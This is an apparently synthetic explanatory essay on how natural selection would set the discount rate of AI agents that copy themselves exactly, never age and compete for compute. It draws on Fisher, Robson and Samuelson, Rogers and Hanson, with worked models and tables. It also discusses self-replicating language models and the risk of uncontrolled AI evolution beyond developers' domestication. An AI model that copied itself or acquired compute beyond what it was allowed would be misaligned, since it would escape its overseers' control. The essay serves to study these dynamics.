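# Evolved time preference in AI agents that copy themselves and do not age

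## The question and the ideas it needs

Evolved time preference is the degree of patience that natural selection favours in a population. Economists and biologists have studied it mostly in people and animals. They use how fast a population grows and how often its members die to work out how strongly a successful member should discount the future. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to pursue goals over many steps, provided that the agents copy themselves, do not wear out with age, and compete for compute (the hardware and running time they need to act and copy themselves).

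Suppose such an agent has enough compute to make one copy of itself today. If it holds off for thirty days, it will be able to make two. Which choice leaves it with more successors depends on what the early copy does in the meantime. Where copies like it double in number every twenty days, the one copy has turned into about 2.8 agents by day thirty, and waiting for two was a mistake. Where doubling takes sixty days, the one copy has turned into about 1.4, and waiting was right. The two choices tie when doubling takes exactly thirty days. (All this supposes that nothing ends the agent while it waits. If something might, waiting looks worse.)

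Selection can act on the answer without any agent doing this arithmetic. A population might start with half its agents always taking the one copy now and half always waiting for the two, with every copy following its parent's rule. If doubling takes twenty days, the agents that copy at once make up a larger share each month, until hardly any of the others remain. An observer could then offer the remaining agents choices between copies now and copies later, and infer a discount rate from what they choose, even though no agent ever calculated one. Saying that selection sets a discount rate means only that it leaves agents whose choices imply that rate.

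The economists Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, make the same point about people. They suppose that evolution gave people tastes for food, shelter and status, shaped long ago by how those tastes affected reproduction. They do not claim that anyone weighs the reproductive consequences of each decision. A reader commenting on *Evolved Desires*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, wrote that evolution selects for "behavioral strategies, not utility functions". An evolved habit can therefore outlast the conditions that produced it. Agents whose ancestors multiplied during a glut of compute could keep copying themselves hastily after the glut ended, at least until selection adapted them to the shortage.

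### Terms

A discount rate measures how much less weight an agent's choices give to a gain for each unit of time it is delayed. An agent that is indifferent between 100 copies today and 102 tomorrow discounts copies at about 2% a day. The same agent may discount wealth at a different rate, and utility (economists' measure of how much an outcome matters to the chooser) at a third, so we have to say what is being discounted.

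Collins, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, mentions some ordinary reasons to discount a future benefit. It may never arrive, population growth may make it worth less when it does, and the person waiting may die first. Pure time preference is the discounting that remains after accounting for such reasons, when someone values later utility less only because it is later. Economists often use "time preference" for all of this discounting together, which causes confusion only when the question is whether an agent is patient. A man who takes 100 dollars today over 110 next year because he is gravely ill has a high discount rate on money but possibly no pure time preference. Extreme patience means pure time preference close to zero, so an extremely patient agent might still have ordinary reasons to make a copy today rather than wait.

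The growth rate of a population or lineage, which biologists also call the Malthusian parameter, is the long-run exponential rate at which it increases. At 1% a day, numbers double in about 69 days. The growth rate depends on the copying rate, which is the number of new copies a running agent makes per unit of time, and the deletion rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a running agent ends permanently, whatever the cause. The deletion rate is the software counterpart of the death rate. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) discusses the objection that a language model cannot properly be alive or dead, since people can switch it off and start it again. Such a pause does not count as a deletion here, because it is not permanent.

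Non-ageing agents have copying and deletion rates that do not depend on their age. People's death rates do change with age. Among hunter-gatherers, according to estimates that Robson and Samuelson cite, about 1% of ten-year-olds die each year, compared with about 4% of sixty-year-olds. A non-ageing agent with a deletion rate of 1% a day faces the same 1% risk on its first day and its thousandth, and at every age it has an average of a hundred days left. Such agents are still mortal, and about 97% of them would be deleted within a year.

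A lineage is an agent together with all the copies that descend from it and carry its dispositions. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model evolving AI mathematically as lineages of asexually reproducing individuals. The individuals in each lineage inherit one behaviour, and natural selection favours the behaviour whose lineage grows fastest. In such models, a disposition can spread even if most of the agents that carry it are deleted, as long as enough of them copy themselves first.

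### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ from one another (variation). These differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness, or differential replication). Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). He wrote that a population will change as long as these principles hold.

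He also pointed out that the principles don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, which could be genetic or cultural. Nor do they require scarcity. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other. Any entities with variation, reproduction and heredity may evolve. Lewontin applied the idea to entities as small as molecules and as large as ecosystems, and nothing in the principles excludes software.

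*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the conditions for natural selection to AI agents in general. AIs vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. They have heredity because new systems are adapted from previous versions, and because AIs can easily store information and pass it on. They differ in fitness because more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving AIs are more likely to displace the others.

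That list covers agents as a whole, but the question about time preference needs narrower conditions. Agents would have to differ in how readily they wait, whether the difference is in the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), in standing instructions or in the code around the model. A successor would have to inherit its predecessor's readiness to wait, and copying fidelity is the probability that it does. Waiting would also have to change the number of successors. If an outside party allots all the compute and ignores what the agents choose, patience does not affect replication and selection cannot act on it, however faithfully the agents copy.

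The more exactly a parent is copied, the less its offspring vary, and software can be copied perfectly. Hintze points out that a language model which copies its own weight file replicates exactly, and concludes that it cannot evolve because no new variants arise. To get variation, he had to make reproduction harder. He used a short program as the genome. Running the program trains a small new language model to reproduce the program's text, and the new model's output, including any errors, becomes the next genome. The simplest version was 1,791 bytes long and produced a network of about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations he drew 20 offspring from each model, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. The errors in the rest were all fatal, because nearly any error in a program breaks it. When he added about a thousand bytes of comments that never run to the genome, a harmless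 misspelling appeared in one viable offspring, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it. So variation can arise and be inherited in a language model, at least in a sandbox and at toy scale.

In some of his other experiments, where the weights themselves served as the genome, populations switched off their mutation and stopped adapting. Without mutation, no new degrees of patience can appear, but selection can still act on those already present. One of Lewontin's two bacterial strains can outgrow the other without any new mutations. Similarly, if a patient lineage and an impatient lineage both copy themselves perfectly, their shares of the population will still shift for as long as they grow at different speeds.

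### Fisher's loan

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher set out the idea that population growth implies a discount rate. *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* (Collins, 2013) reproduces the passage and notes that it came more than fifty years before the modern economic arguments. Fisher compared a birth to a loan, in which the newborn receives a life and repays it later in offspring. He then asked what interest rate would make the repayments worth exactly as much as the loan.

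In symbols, let $l_x$ be the fraction of newborns still alive at age $x$, and $b_x$ the rate at which individuals of that age reproduce. The rate Fisher wanted is the $m$ that solves

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-mx}\, l_x\, b_x\, dx = 1 .$$

The factor $e^{-mx}$ discounts an offspring produced when the parent is age $x$, just as a banker discounts a payment due in $x$ years. The equation requires the discounted offspring to add up to the one life lent. Fisher pointed out that the discount rate $m$ is also the population's growth rate.

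To see why, consider agents that each make one copy at ten days old and another at twenty days, and then end. The equation becomes $e^{-10m} + e^{-20m} = 1$, which gives $m$ of about 4.8% a day. At that rate of interest, the first copy repays 0.62 of the loan and the second repays 0.38. A population of such agents also grows by 4.8% a day, or about 62% every ten days. Interest discounts a copy that arrives ten days later because that copy joins a population 62% larger and makes up a correspondingly smaller share of it.

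Fisher noticed that human populations, even in thinly settled countries, did not seem to grow as fast as money earned interest. Robson and Samuelson later described a similar gap, between estimates of people's discount rates as high as 12 to 20% a year and a population growth rate that averaged roughly zero over two million years. Collins thinks explaining the gap requires further ideas, such as risks that strike a whole population at once. The simplest version of the theory predicts poorly for the one species for which there are good measurements, which is a reason to be cautious about its forecasts for AI agents.

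### Two predictions

Fisher's reasoning implies that, among agents that copy themselves, selection favours those that discount later copies at the rate at which the population grows. We can call this the growth-rate prediction. In Robson and Samuelson's fuller version (2009, *American Economic Review*), the discount rate also includes the death rate, provided that the risks strike individuals independently. If a software population doubles every thirty days, a copy made a year from now counts for about one 4,600th of a copy made today. On this account, agents that can copy themselves easily and quickly should care very little about copies they could make next year.

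The patience prediction, by contrast, holds that competition drives pure time preference down towards zero, so that the surviving agents give next year's utility, or next century's, nearly the same weight as today's. The earliest easily traced statement of it for humanity's possible successors is a message Robin Hanson posted to an online discussion list in April 1997. In that message, *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) expected a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". "Asexual" here means that offspring inherit everything from one parent, as a copied program does, and "Bayesians" are agents that revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Hanson based the prediction of patience partly on an economic model of selection among investors, in which those who discount the future least end up with the wealth. He wrote of "our future descendants" and did not mention AI,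 so applying his forecast to AI agents is a modest extension of it.

Hanson seems to have partly accepted both predictions. In *Evolved Desires* he wrote that asexual creatures lack one of the reasons sexual creatures have for discounting, but that both kinds still discount for population growth. This hints that the two predictions may be about different quantities, since one discounts copies and the other discounts utility.

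Both are predictions, derived from models, of what would happen to patience if agents inherited it, if it affected how many successors they left, and if the process ran for long enough. Nobody has observed a population of self-copying AI agents competing for compute over evolutionary time. Hintze notes that simple self-replicating programs have evolved in computers for decades, and his own small language models now do so too. But he judges that lineages of large language models competing for compute and energy are "still far off". Passing on a large model's knowledge by training costs too much, and copying its weights produces no variation. Lo and Zhao's work is entirely theoretical.

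Researchers disagree about how soon AI systems could evolve in this way. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in PNAS that AI systems meeting all the criteria for Darwinian evolution may soon emerge (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a grave threat but thought they overstated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that, under the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is serious. Their argument concerns whether to act and does not resolve Boudry's doubt about timing.

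Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the cycles of variation and selection AI developers already run are a form of domestication, because people set the benchmarks and control which systems reproduce. Under domestication, a model's readiness to wait spreads if developers and their customers like the results. Fisher's interest rate and Hanson's patience need not play a role until copying depends on what the agents themselves do.

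## Why selection discounts later copies at the growth rate plus the death rate

Fisher's interest rate applies to offspring after allowing for the chance that the parent doesn't live to have them. An agent deciding whether to wait has to account for that risk itself, because it can only make next month's copies if it is still running then. Robson and Samuelson model this risk separately from population growth, which shows why the two are added together.

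### The model

Time is divided into periods, say weeks. At the start of each week, an agent of age $\tau$ makes $x_\tau$ copies on average. Each agent, including each new copy, then survives to the next week with probability $S$, whatever its age. After some last age $T$, an agent makes no more copies and we stop counting it. Whether it then dies or keeps running doesn't affect how fast its lineage grows. Copies inherit the whole list $x_1, \dots, x_T$ from their parent.

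Because the population is large and the risks are independent, the total number of copies can be calculated from the average per agent. If each of a million agents has an even chance of making no copies or two, together they make almost exactly a million. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, conclude that under independent risks only the expected number of offspring affects which type spreads.

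Let $N_\tau(t)$ be the number of agents of age $\tau$ in week $t$. Next week's one-week-olds are the surviving copies made this week, and every older group consists of survivors from the group one week younger:

$$N_1(t+1) = S\,[x_1 N_1(t) + \dots + x_T N_T(t)], \qquad N_{\tau+1}(t+1) = S\,N_\tau(t).$$

Whatever mix of ages the population starts with, it settles into a pattern in which every age group multiplies by the same factor $\varphi$ each week. (This requires a mild condition, which holds if agents copy at two neighbouring ages.) The growth rate is $\ln \varphi$. In the settled pattern, each age group is $S/\varphi$ times the size of the group one week younger, because only a fraction $S$ of it survived the extra week and it began as a smaller generation. Putting these proportions into the first equation gives

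$$\Phi = x_1 + \frac{x_2}{\Phi} + \frac{x_3}{\Phi^2} + \dots + \frac{x_T}{\Phi^{T-1}}, \qquad \text{where } \Phi = \frac{\varphi}{S}.$$

A copy made one week later is divided by $\Phi$ one more time. Suppose a mutant lineage gives up some early copies for more numerous later ones. If the trade raises the right-hand side, $\Phi$ has to rise to restore the balance, and since $S$ is the same for everyone, the mutants grow faster than the rest. If the trade lowers the right-hand side, they grow more slowly and dwindle as a share of the population. The lineages left at the end are the ones that would refuse any trade offering fewer than $\Phi$ copies next week for each copy this week. Their discount rate on copies is therefore

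$$\ln \Phi = \ln \varphi + (-\ln S),$$

which is the growth rate plus the death rate. With $S = 0.95$, for example, the death rate $-\ln S$ is about 5.1% a week.

Robson and Samuelson add the growth and death rates because an agent that delays making a copy falls behind the rest of the population. During each week of delay, the population multiplies by $\varphi$, while the agent survives with probability $S$. To keep up, the agent has to make more copies later, by a factor of $\varphi/S$ for each week it waits.

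If an offer of "1.2 copies in three weeks" means 1.2 copies provided the agent is still running, the right discount rate is the growth rate plus the death rate. If the 1.2 already allows for the chance that something deletes the agent first, the right rate is the growth rate alone. Robson and Robalino call the sum a pure rate of time preference, but it consists entirely of growth and risk, so it is not pure time preference in the strict sense.

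### Agents that do not age

For a non-ageing agent, $x$ is the same at every age and there is no last age. The right-hand side becomes an endless geometric series, and the equation reduces to

$$\Phi = \frac{x\,\Phi}{\Phi - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Phi = 1 + x.$$

We can check this without the series. Each week one agent becomes $1 + x$ agents, of which a fraction $S$ survive. So $\varphi = S(1+x)$, and dividing by $S$ leaves $1 + x$.

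Suppose each agent makes 0.1 copies a week on average. Then $\Phi$ is 1.1 and the discount rate is $\ln 1.1$, about 9.5% a week. Now suppose an agent can make either one extra copy today or, if it is still running in three weeks, an average of 1.2 extra copies then. Assume for now that nothing ever deletes an agent. The copy made today starts copying too, and after three weeks it and its descendants number $1.1^3 = 1.331$ on average. Waiting yields only 1.2, so a lineage that copies today outgrows one that waits. Waiting would be the better choice if it yielded 1.4 copies.

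Fisher's equation gives the continuous-time version. If agents copy at rate $b$ and die at rate $\mu$, a fraction $e^{-\mu x}$ of them are still running at age $x$, and his equation becomes

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-(m+\mu)x}\, b\, dx = \frac{b}{m+\mu} = 1.$$

So $m + \mu = b$, and the discount rate is the copying rate. Agents that copy once every ten weeks discount later copies at 10% a week (the 9.5% above is slightly lower because copying there happened only once a week). Agents that copy once a day on average would value a copy made a week from now at less than a thousandth of a copy made today.

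In practice an agent is more likely to divide up compute than to choose between offers of copies. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) gives an example in which each individual splits a fixed endowment between two chances to reproduce. In a version with made-up numbers, every agent copies itself at one week old, and nine in ten survive to copy themselves again at two weeks old, after which they end. Each agent has one unit of compute to divide between the two occasions. The average number of copies it makes on each occasion is the square root of the compute it uses then, so doubling the compute less than doubles the copies.

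The fastest-growing lineage uses about 65% of its compute at the first chance and grows by a factor of 1.237 a week. It values a second-week copy at 0.73 of a first-week copy, which is the survival chance of 0.9 divided by 1.237. A lineage that allowed for the risk of deletion but ignored growth would use about 55% at the first chance and grow by a factor of 1.232 a week. This difference compounds, so the first lineage doubles in size relative to the second about every 180 weeks.

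### Why universal safety does not bring patience

It seems natural that agents with less to fear from deletion would be more willing to wait. In this model they are not. The equation for $\Phi$ contains the copying numbers $x_1, \dots, x_T$ but not $S$. If nothing else limits growth, a change in the death rate moves the growth rate by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the discount rate stays where it was. For agents making 0.1 copies a week:

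| Weekly survival $S$ | Growth factor $\varphi$ | Growth rate | Death rate | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 9.5% | 0% | 9.5% |
| 0.95 | 1.045 | 4.4% | 5.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.909 | 1.000 | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.990 | −1.0% | 10.5% | 9.5% |

With $S = 0.95$, a copy made today becomes 1.141 agents on average after three weeks. An agent that waits has an 86% chance of surviving those three weeks, so an offer of 1.2 copies at the end of them is worth 1.029 on average. The agent refuses, as it did when nothing could delete it, because deletion reduces the expected return from waiting and the expected number of agents descended from the early copy by the same proportion. Agents in the last row, whose population is shrinking, also refuse.

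In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive the same result for populations whose copying and death rates vary with age. If mortality falls by the same amount at every age, the growth rate rises by that amount.

So immortal agents would still be impatient. Robson and Samuelson stress that their agents discount the future even without uncertainty. Those agents have a reason to hurry because the rest of the population keeps multiplying. In work by Dasgupta and Maskin and by Sozou, discounting instead comes from the risk that a future meal will disappear before an agent can eat it, perhaps because a rival takes it first. Those models assume that evolution favours the largest undiscounted total of consumption, so without that risk agents would have no reason to hurry.

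The result depends on every agent becoming safer, because an agent that is safer than its competitors has more reason to be patient. Suppose that agents generally survive each week with probability 0.95, and that one of them gets permanent protection which its copies do not share. Its early copy still becomes 1.141 agents on average after three weeks, but the protected agent is certain to collect the 1.2 from waiting, so it should wait. If every agent gets the same protection, the early copy becomes 1.331 agents on average, and waiting is a mistake again.

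Selection could produce that difference only if lineages inherited a conditional rule, such as waiting when protected and hurrying otherwise. Robson and Robalino argue that selection can favour such flexibility when individuals can observe their circumstances, at least if those circumstances change only rarely. Robson and Samuelson also cite Wilson and Daly's finding that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher death rates tend to have children earlier. This finding need not conflict with the table, because the people of one neighbourhood can face extra danger without changing how fast the wider population grows, and in that case their discount rate does rise.

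The change in mortality must also affect all ages alike. When survival varies with age, Robson and Robalino's formula compares the growth factor with survival at the age when the individual waits. Suppose only half of new copies survive their first week, perhaps because many are faulty, while established agents never die. If each agent makes 0.1 copies a week, the population multiplies by 1.05 each week, and an established agent discounts later copies at about 4.9% a week. If all new copies survived, it would discount them at 9.5%. Making new copies safer makes their parents less patient, because an early copy then brings more descendants while waiting is no safer.

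Biologists who study ageing have found the same cancellation. George Williams's influential hypothesis was that animals with low adult death rates should age slowly, since more of them live long enough to benefit from a sound body in later life. *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* (Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski, 2017) reports that field evidence for this is mixed and that formal theory never supported it in this simple form. In a population free to grow, extra deaths spread evenly over all ages slow growth by an equal amount, so the mix of ages and the strength of selection at each age stay the same. *The pace and shape of ant ageing* likewise concludes that mortality of this kind cannot explain how species age unless crowding also has an effect. So when compute is scarce, growth may not offset a lower death rate in the same way.

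We can therefore calculate the discount rate without knowing the death rate. Robson and Robalino describe it as the growth rate that a population would have with no mortality. They estimate it for people using the Ache, a hunter-gatherer group in Paraguay. If women had children from age 15 to 45, with a 0.15 chance each year of bearing a daughter, and nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5% a year, so selection would favour discounting later births at that rate.

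Our ancestors' numbers barely grew, so their growth and death rates add up to only about 2% a year, the rate Robson and Robalino take as ordinary mortality. They attribute the missing 3.5% to rare catastrophes, which a model with only independent risks leaves out. For software agents, the sum of the two rates would be the easier part to estimate, because a developer could measure how quickly agents copy themselves in a test where nothing deletes them.

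### Where other fields get their discount rates

Robson and Samuelson derive the discount rate from births and deaths, but most other fields that study waiting assume one. Tannira and Bettencourt compare how evolutionary biology, economics and machine learning treat the decision of how long to wait. In each field, they separate the reward, which usually grows while the agent waits, from the discount, which makes a later reward count for less. The best policy is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two rates become equal.

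An offer that rises from one copy to 1.2 over three weeks grows by about 6.1% a week. Our non-ageing agents discount at 9.5% a week, so they should copy now. If both rates stay constant, an agent that is right to wait today will also be right to wait tomorrow, and it will never collect. There is a definite best time to collect only if the reward's growth rate falls. For a reward that starts from nothing and gains the same amount each week, that time in weeks is one divided by the weekly discount rate, which is about ten and a half weeks at 9.5% and a hundred weeks at 1%.

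The rule also covers when an organism should begin to reproduce. Tannira and Bettencourt find that it should delay maturity while the number of offspring it could produce is growing faster than the discount rate. The counterpart for an AI agent would be spending compute on improving itself before making its first copy. They add that higher mortality moves reproduction to younger ages, but this holds only if something else keeps the growth rate from falling by the same amount. Their equation for the age at maturity includes growth and mortality only as a sum, so if mortality rises equally at all ages and the growth rate falls to match, the best age to start stays the same.

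Economists usually treat the discount rate as a matter of people's tastes. In a standard model of saving, they assume a rate of pure time preference and use it to calculate how much people will save. Tannira and Bettencourt note, however, that some economists have derived part of the rate from mortality.

In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them for what they do, the designer usually picks the discount rate for computational convenience. The designer multiplies each reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Tannira and Bettencourt mention another common interpretation, in which the factor is the probability that the task continues for one more step. A factor of 0.99 would then mean a 1% chance of stopping at each step, which plays the same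 role as the death rate in Robson and Samuelson's sum. The growth rate, the other term in that sum, has no equivalent here because a program learning on its own has no growing population to fall behind. A model trained with this factor might therefore be much more or less patient than selection would favour once it began copying itself.

Tannira and Bettencourt consider one agent at a time and leave out risks that affect many agents at once. Their separation of reward from discount shows why an agent's patience is hard to measure. If an agent chooses one copy today over two next month, it may discount the future steeply, or it may expect the two copies to be worth less by the time they arrive. To find the discount rate, an experimenter would have to vary the reward's growth independently of the risk of losing it.

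## What changes when agents copy exactly and do not age

The rule that the discount rate equals the growth rate plus the death rate assumes that a copy inherits all of its parent's dispositions. A human child inherits only half of each parent's genes, and its parents grow old while it grows up. Researchers have used both facts to explain why people are impatient, so an agent that copies itself exactly and never ages might lack much of that impatience.

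### Sharing half of one's genes

Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considered a mother who gives up some resources now so that her daughter will have more later. Suppose a rare gene makes mothers do this. The daughter has an even chance of carrying the gene, so a benefit to her does half as much to spread it as the same benefit to her mother would. Rogers set the delay at one generation, so that the daughter receives the benefit at the age at which her mother paid for it. The two then have equal prospects of further children, and only the factor of one half and population growth remain. The gene breaks even if the investment earns a yearly return of

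$$i = \frac{\ln 2}{G} + m,$$

where $G$ is the length of a generation in years and $m$ is the growth rate. With a generation of 28.9 years (the figure for Taiwan in 1906) and no growth, the return is 2.4% a year. Rogers called it roughly 2%, and thought it agreed reasonably well with long-term interest rates after inflation.

In a published comment on the paper, Robson and Szentes (2008) argued that this figure does not follow. A 20-year-old who saves for her newborn needs 3.5% a year to double her money in 20 years. A 30-year-old who does the same has 30 years, so she needs only 2.3%. At an interest rate of 3%, the younger mother should save nothing for this purpose, while the older one has reason to save more. Rogers's calculation depends on mothers being at the break-even point, but no single rate puts both of them there. Robson and Szentes also objected that he valued all newborns equally,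 although a child whose parents save for it is more likely to survive, and that he left the risk of death out of the rate. They accepted that the factor of one half matters, but did not accept that it yields a particular interest rate.

For an exact copy, the relatedness of one half becomes one, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, only population growth is left. Rogers pointed this out when he explained why his result differed from that of *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990), which models parents and offspring as genetically identical. In that model, selection favours agents that act as if the well-being of every generation counted equally. Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, likewise found that transfers between generations in a one-sex population lead to an interest rate equal to the growth rate.

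It is less clear that exact copying makes agents more patient overall. Robson and colleagues compared sexual and asexual parents who divide their resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Sexual parents keep more for themselves, because each newborn carries only half their genes. This makes them more likely to be alive next year, so they have less reason to hurry. The factor of one half cancels when a parent compares children now with children later, because it applies to both. Robson and colleagues concluded that, under plausible conditions, sexual reproduction makes parents more patient, which implies that giving it up would make them less patient.

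In the model by Robson and colleagues, no one can store resources, because hunter-gatherers had few ways to do so, whereas the mother in Rogers's model can invest for decades. An AI agent that can hold money or reserve compute is more like that mother. Whether its successor is a half-copy or a full copy affects how it weighs its own gain now against the successor's gain later.

### Hanson's argument and McCluskey's objection

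Hanson's 1997 forecast of very patient descendants depends on removing the factor of one half that sexual reproduction introduces. He took Blume and Easley's model of selection among investors to describe asexual reproduction, and contrasted it with sexual reproduction, which in a stable population favours discounting by a factor of two per generation. He also assumed that people are getting better at exchanging information by means other than sex. If so, sex loses its advantage, and asexual reproducers should outcompete sexual ones because they discount the future less.

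Hanson credited Hansson and Stuart with the factor of two and with the finding that young males discount the future heavily while children and men over 35 do not, but both look like Rogers's results. Rogers calculated that children discount delays of five to ten years slowly, young adults very quickly and older adults at rates in between, with separate curves for men and women. He also wrote that his model, unlike Hansson and Stuart's, allowed for sexual reproduction and covered time preference within a generation. A model without these features could hardly show how boys differ from young men. The apparent misattribution does not damage Hanson's argument, because the paper he named describes the asexual case, in which agents do not discount later generations.

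Another member of the list asked whether the big difference came from sexuality, mortality or both. Hanson replied (1997, *Re: Evolved Preferences*) that it was sexuality, because each child is only half you, which halves your interest in promoting the child's welfare over your own. He added that evolution has "no problems with your dying" to make room for someone with the same selected traits. In another reply (Hanson, 1997), he said he thought the analysis was the same for clones, designed offspring and immortals. He also warned that the models predict growth "as fast as possible", which the patient immortals of science fiction lack.

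Anders Sandberg suggested that growth would be rapid at the edges of an expanding civilisation, while minds at its crowded core would be careful and patient. Hanson answered that the arguments he had cited did not depend on the local growth rate, so they implied patience in both places. If the two regions could make contracts with each other, investors at the core would fund the best projects at the edges, and wealth in both would grow at the same rate.

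Peter McCluskey (1997, *Re: Evolved Preferences*) disputed the premise that sex would lose its advantage. He argued that DNA could always have reproduced asexually, but evolved the more resource-intensive sexual method because it adapts better. He saw no reason to expect a permanent change. He also doubted that someone who had made a thousand direct copies of himself would value one more copy above a second unique child. He added that a trillion copies might dominate any average and still be irrelevant to how society behaves if the person who made them kept most of them isolated in experiments.

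Hanson (1997) argued that until recently, organisms had few long-term investments to make other than children, so the patience that comes with asexual reproduction brought them little benefit. Now people choose between having more children themselves and investing so that their children can have more. He also argued that sex had been the only effective way to pass on information about building better organisms, but uploads (software copies of human minds) and AIs may be able to trade component designs and new knowledge on a vast scale.

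The reply answers McCluskey's main objection only if an agent can buy improvements without changing its time preference. An agent that buys a better program for scheduling its work probably keeps the same time preference. If it buys new weights to replace its own, it may acquire the seller's time preference along with the seller's skill. Trade in designs would then mix inherited traits much as sexual reproduction does, and a successor might again only partly resemble its predecessor.

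### Whether ageing is the real cause

Hanson repeated the factor-of-two argument in a later blog post, *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*. A reader's comment on the post attributed discounting mainly to senescence, the decline of the body with age. The reader asked why a mother would spend on her daughter at all instead of on her own future self, and answered that people transfer little wealth to their future selves because they will be old by then. On this view, relatedness explains little of the discounting, and ageing affects sexual and asexual creatures alike.

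In Rogers's setting, the factor of two requires both ageing and imperfect relatedness. In a stable population with no accidental deaths, a mother who ages and whose daughter shares half her genes discounts by a factor of two over a generation. The factor disappears if the daughter is an exact copy. It also disappears if the daughter shares only half her mother's genes but the mother never ages, because the mother can then keep the investment and use it herself, just as productively, 29 years later. With a 1% yearly risk of accidental death, she has about a 75% chance of surviving to use it, which is still higher than her relatedness of one half to her daughter. Hanson and his critic each identified one of the two conditions.

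According to the corollary on mortality, a change in the death rate that affects all ages equally leaves the discount rate unchanged. Rogers found something similar when he calculated nearly the same discount rate for a female life expectancy of 20 years as for one of 80. He had assumed zero population growth, so a population with high mortality must also have high fertility, and the two effects almost balanced. The corollary doesn't settle whether the ageing explanation is right, because it concerns equal changes at every age, and ageing is a decline that comes late in life.

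We can test it with the agents from the previous section that make 0.1 copies a week. Suppose they now age, in the sense that they stop copying after twenty weeks. The equation for $\Phi$ becomes

$$1 = 0.1\left(\frac{1}{\Phi} + \frac{1}{\Phi^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\Phi^{20}}\right),$$

which gives $\Phi \approx 1.078$ and a discount rate on copies of about 7.5% a week. Without ageing it was 9.5%. Abolishing this kind of ageing therefore makes agents *less* patient about copies, because each early copy now goes on multiplying indefinitely.

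Ageing reduces the value of an agent's own future. An agent in its nineteenth week has almost nothing to gain from repairs that will only help it in its thirtieth, whereas an ageless agent would gain as much from repairs with the same delay in its thousandth week as in its first. The comment is therefore right about the resources an agent uses on itself, but it does not apply to the choice between copying now and copying later.

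Rogers predicted that people's discount rates would differ with age, which he attributed to the decline of fertility after maturity. A 20-year-old woman should discount benefits at 5.9% a year over the first five years, but at only 0.7% a year between the ages of 35 and 40. Her average rate from 20 to 40 is 3.2%, so she should value a benefit at 40 about half as much as the same benefit at 20. For delays of more than fifty years, however, people of every age should discount at about 2%, the rate that comes from relatedness.

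Robson and colleagues offer another explanation for why young adults are impatient. Hunter-gatherers become more productive until about age 45, so parents can probably give more to later children than to earlier ones. Resources are worth more to parents while they are scarce, which gives young adults a reason to want some of their future income sooner. An agent with a steady income and no decline with age has neither reason to be impatient, and Robson and colleagues' formula for its discount rate reduces to the population growth rate plus the death rate.

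A model that runs as well as it did on its first day can still become obsolete as newer models take over its work. Human lineages get around ageing because children start life young, but an exact copy of an outdated model is as outdated as the original. A software lineage can keep up only by changing, and each change may alter its time preference.

### Copying fidelity

Rogers's formula works for other probabilities besides one half. He interpreted the one half as the chance that the recipient carries the gene, given that the donor does. If a successor keeps its predecessor's time preference with probability $h$, the rate at which an agent discounts a successor's gain against its own becomes

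$$m + \frac{-\ln h}{G},$$

where $G$ is now the time between one version and the next. With $h = 1$ the second term disappears, and with $h = 1/2$ it is Rogers's $\ln 2$ per generation.

Hanson reasoned in the same way about memes, ideas that spread from person to person. A meme might lead its host to make sacrifices for a future host. If the future host has only a 10% chance of holding the same idea, he wrote, memes will produce even more impatience than genes, which have a 50% chance of being passed to each child. In the formula, a 10% chance adds $\ln 10$, or 2.3, per generation, compared with 0.69 for genes. The same might apply to a disposition that exists only in an AI agent's written instructions, if the agent's successors usually get new instructions.

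As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer replaces every model after six months, and the new model has the old one's time preference with probability 0.8. A disposition has to survive two replacements to last a year, and its chance of doing so is 0.64. This adds $-2\ln 0.8$, or about 45% a year, to the discount rate. Other values of $h$, with the same six-month interval, give:

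| Fidelity $h$ per replacement | Chance that the disposition lasts a year | Added discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 139% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 461% |

A fidelity of 0.99 is nearly perfect by human standards, but with copying every six months, it adds about as much per year to the discount rate as human relatedness does in Rogers's calculation. This is because a human generation is almost sixty times as long, so human dispositions are copied far less often.

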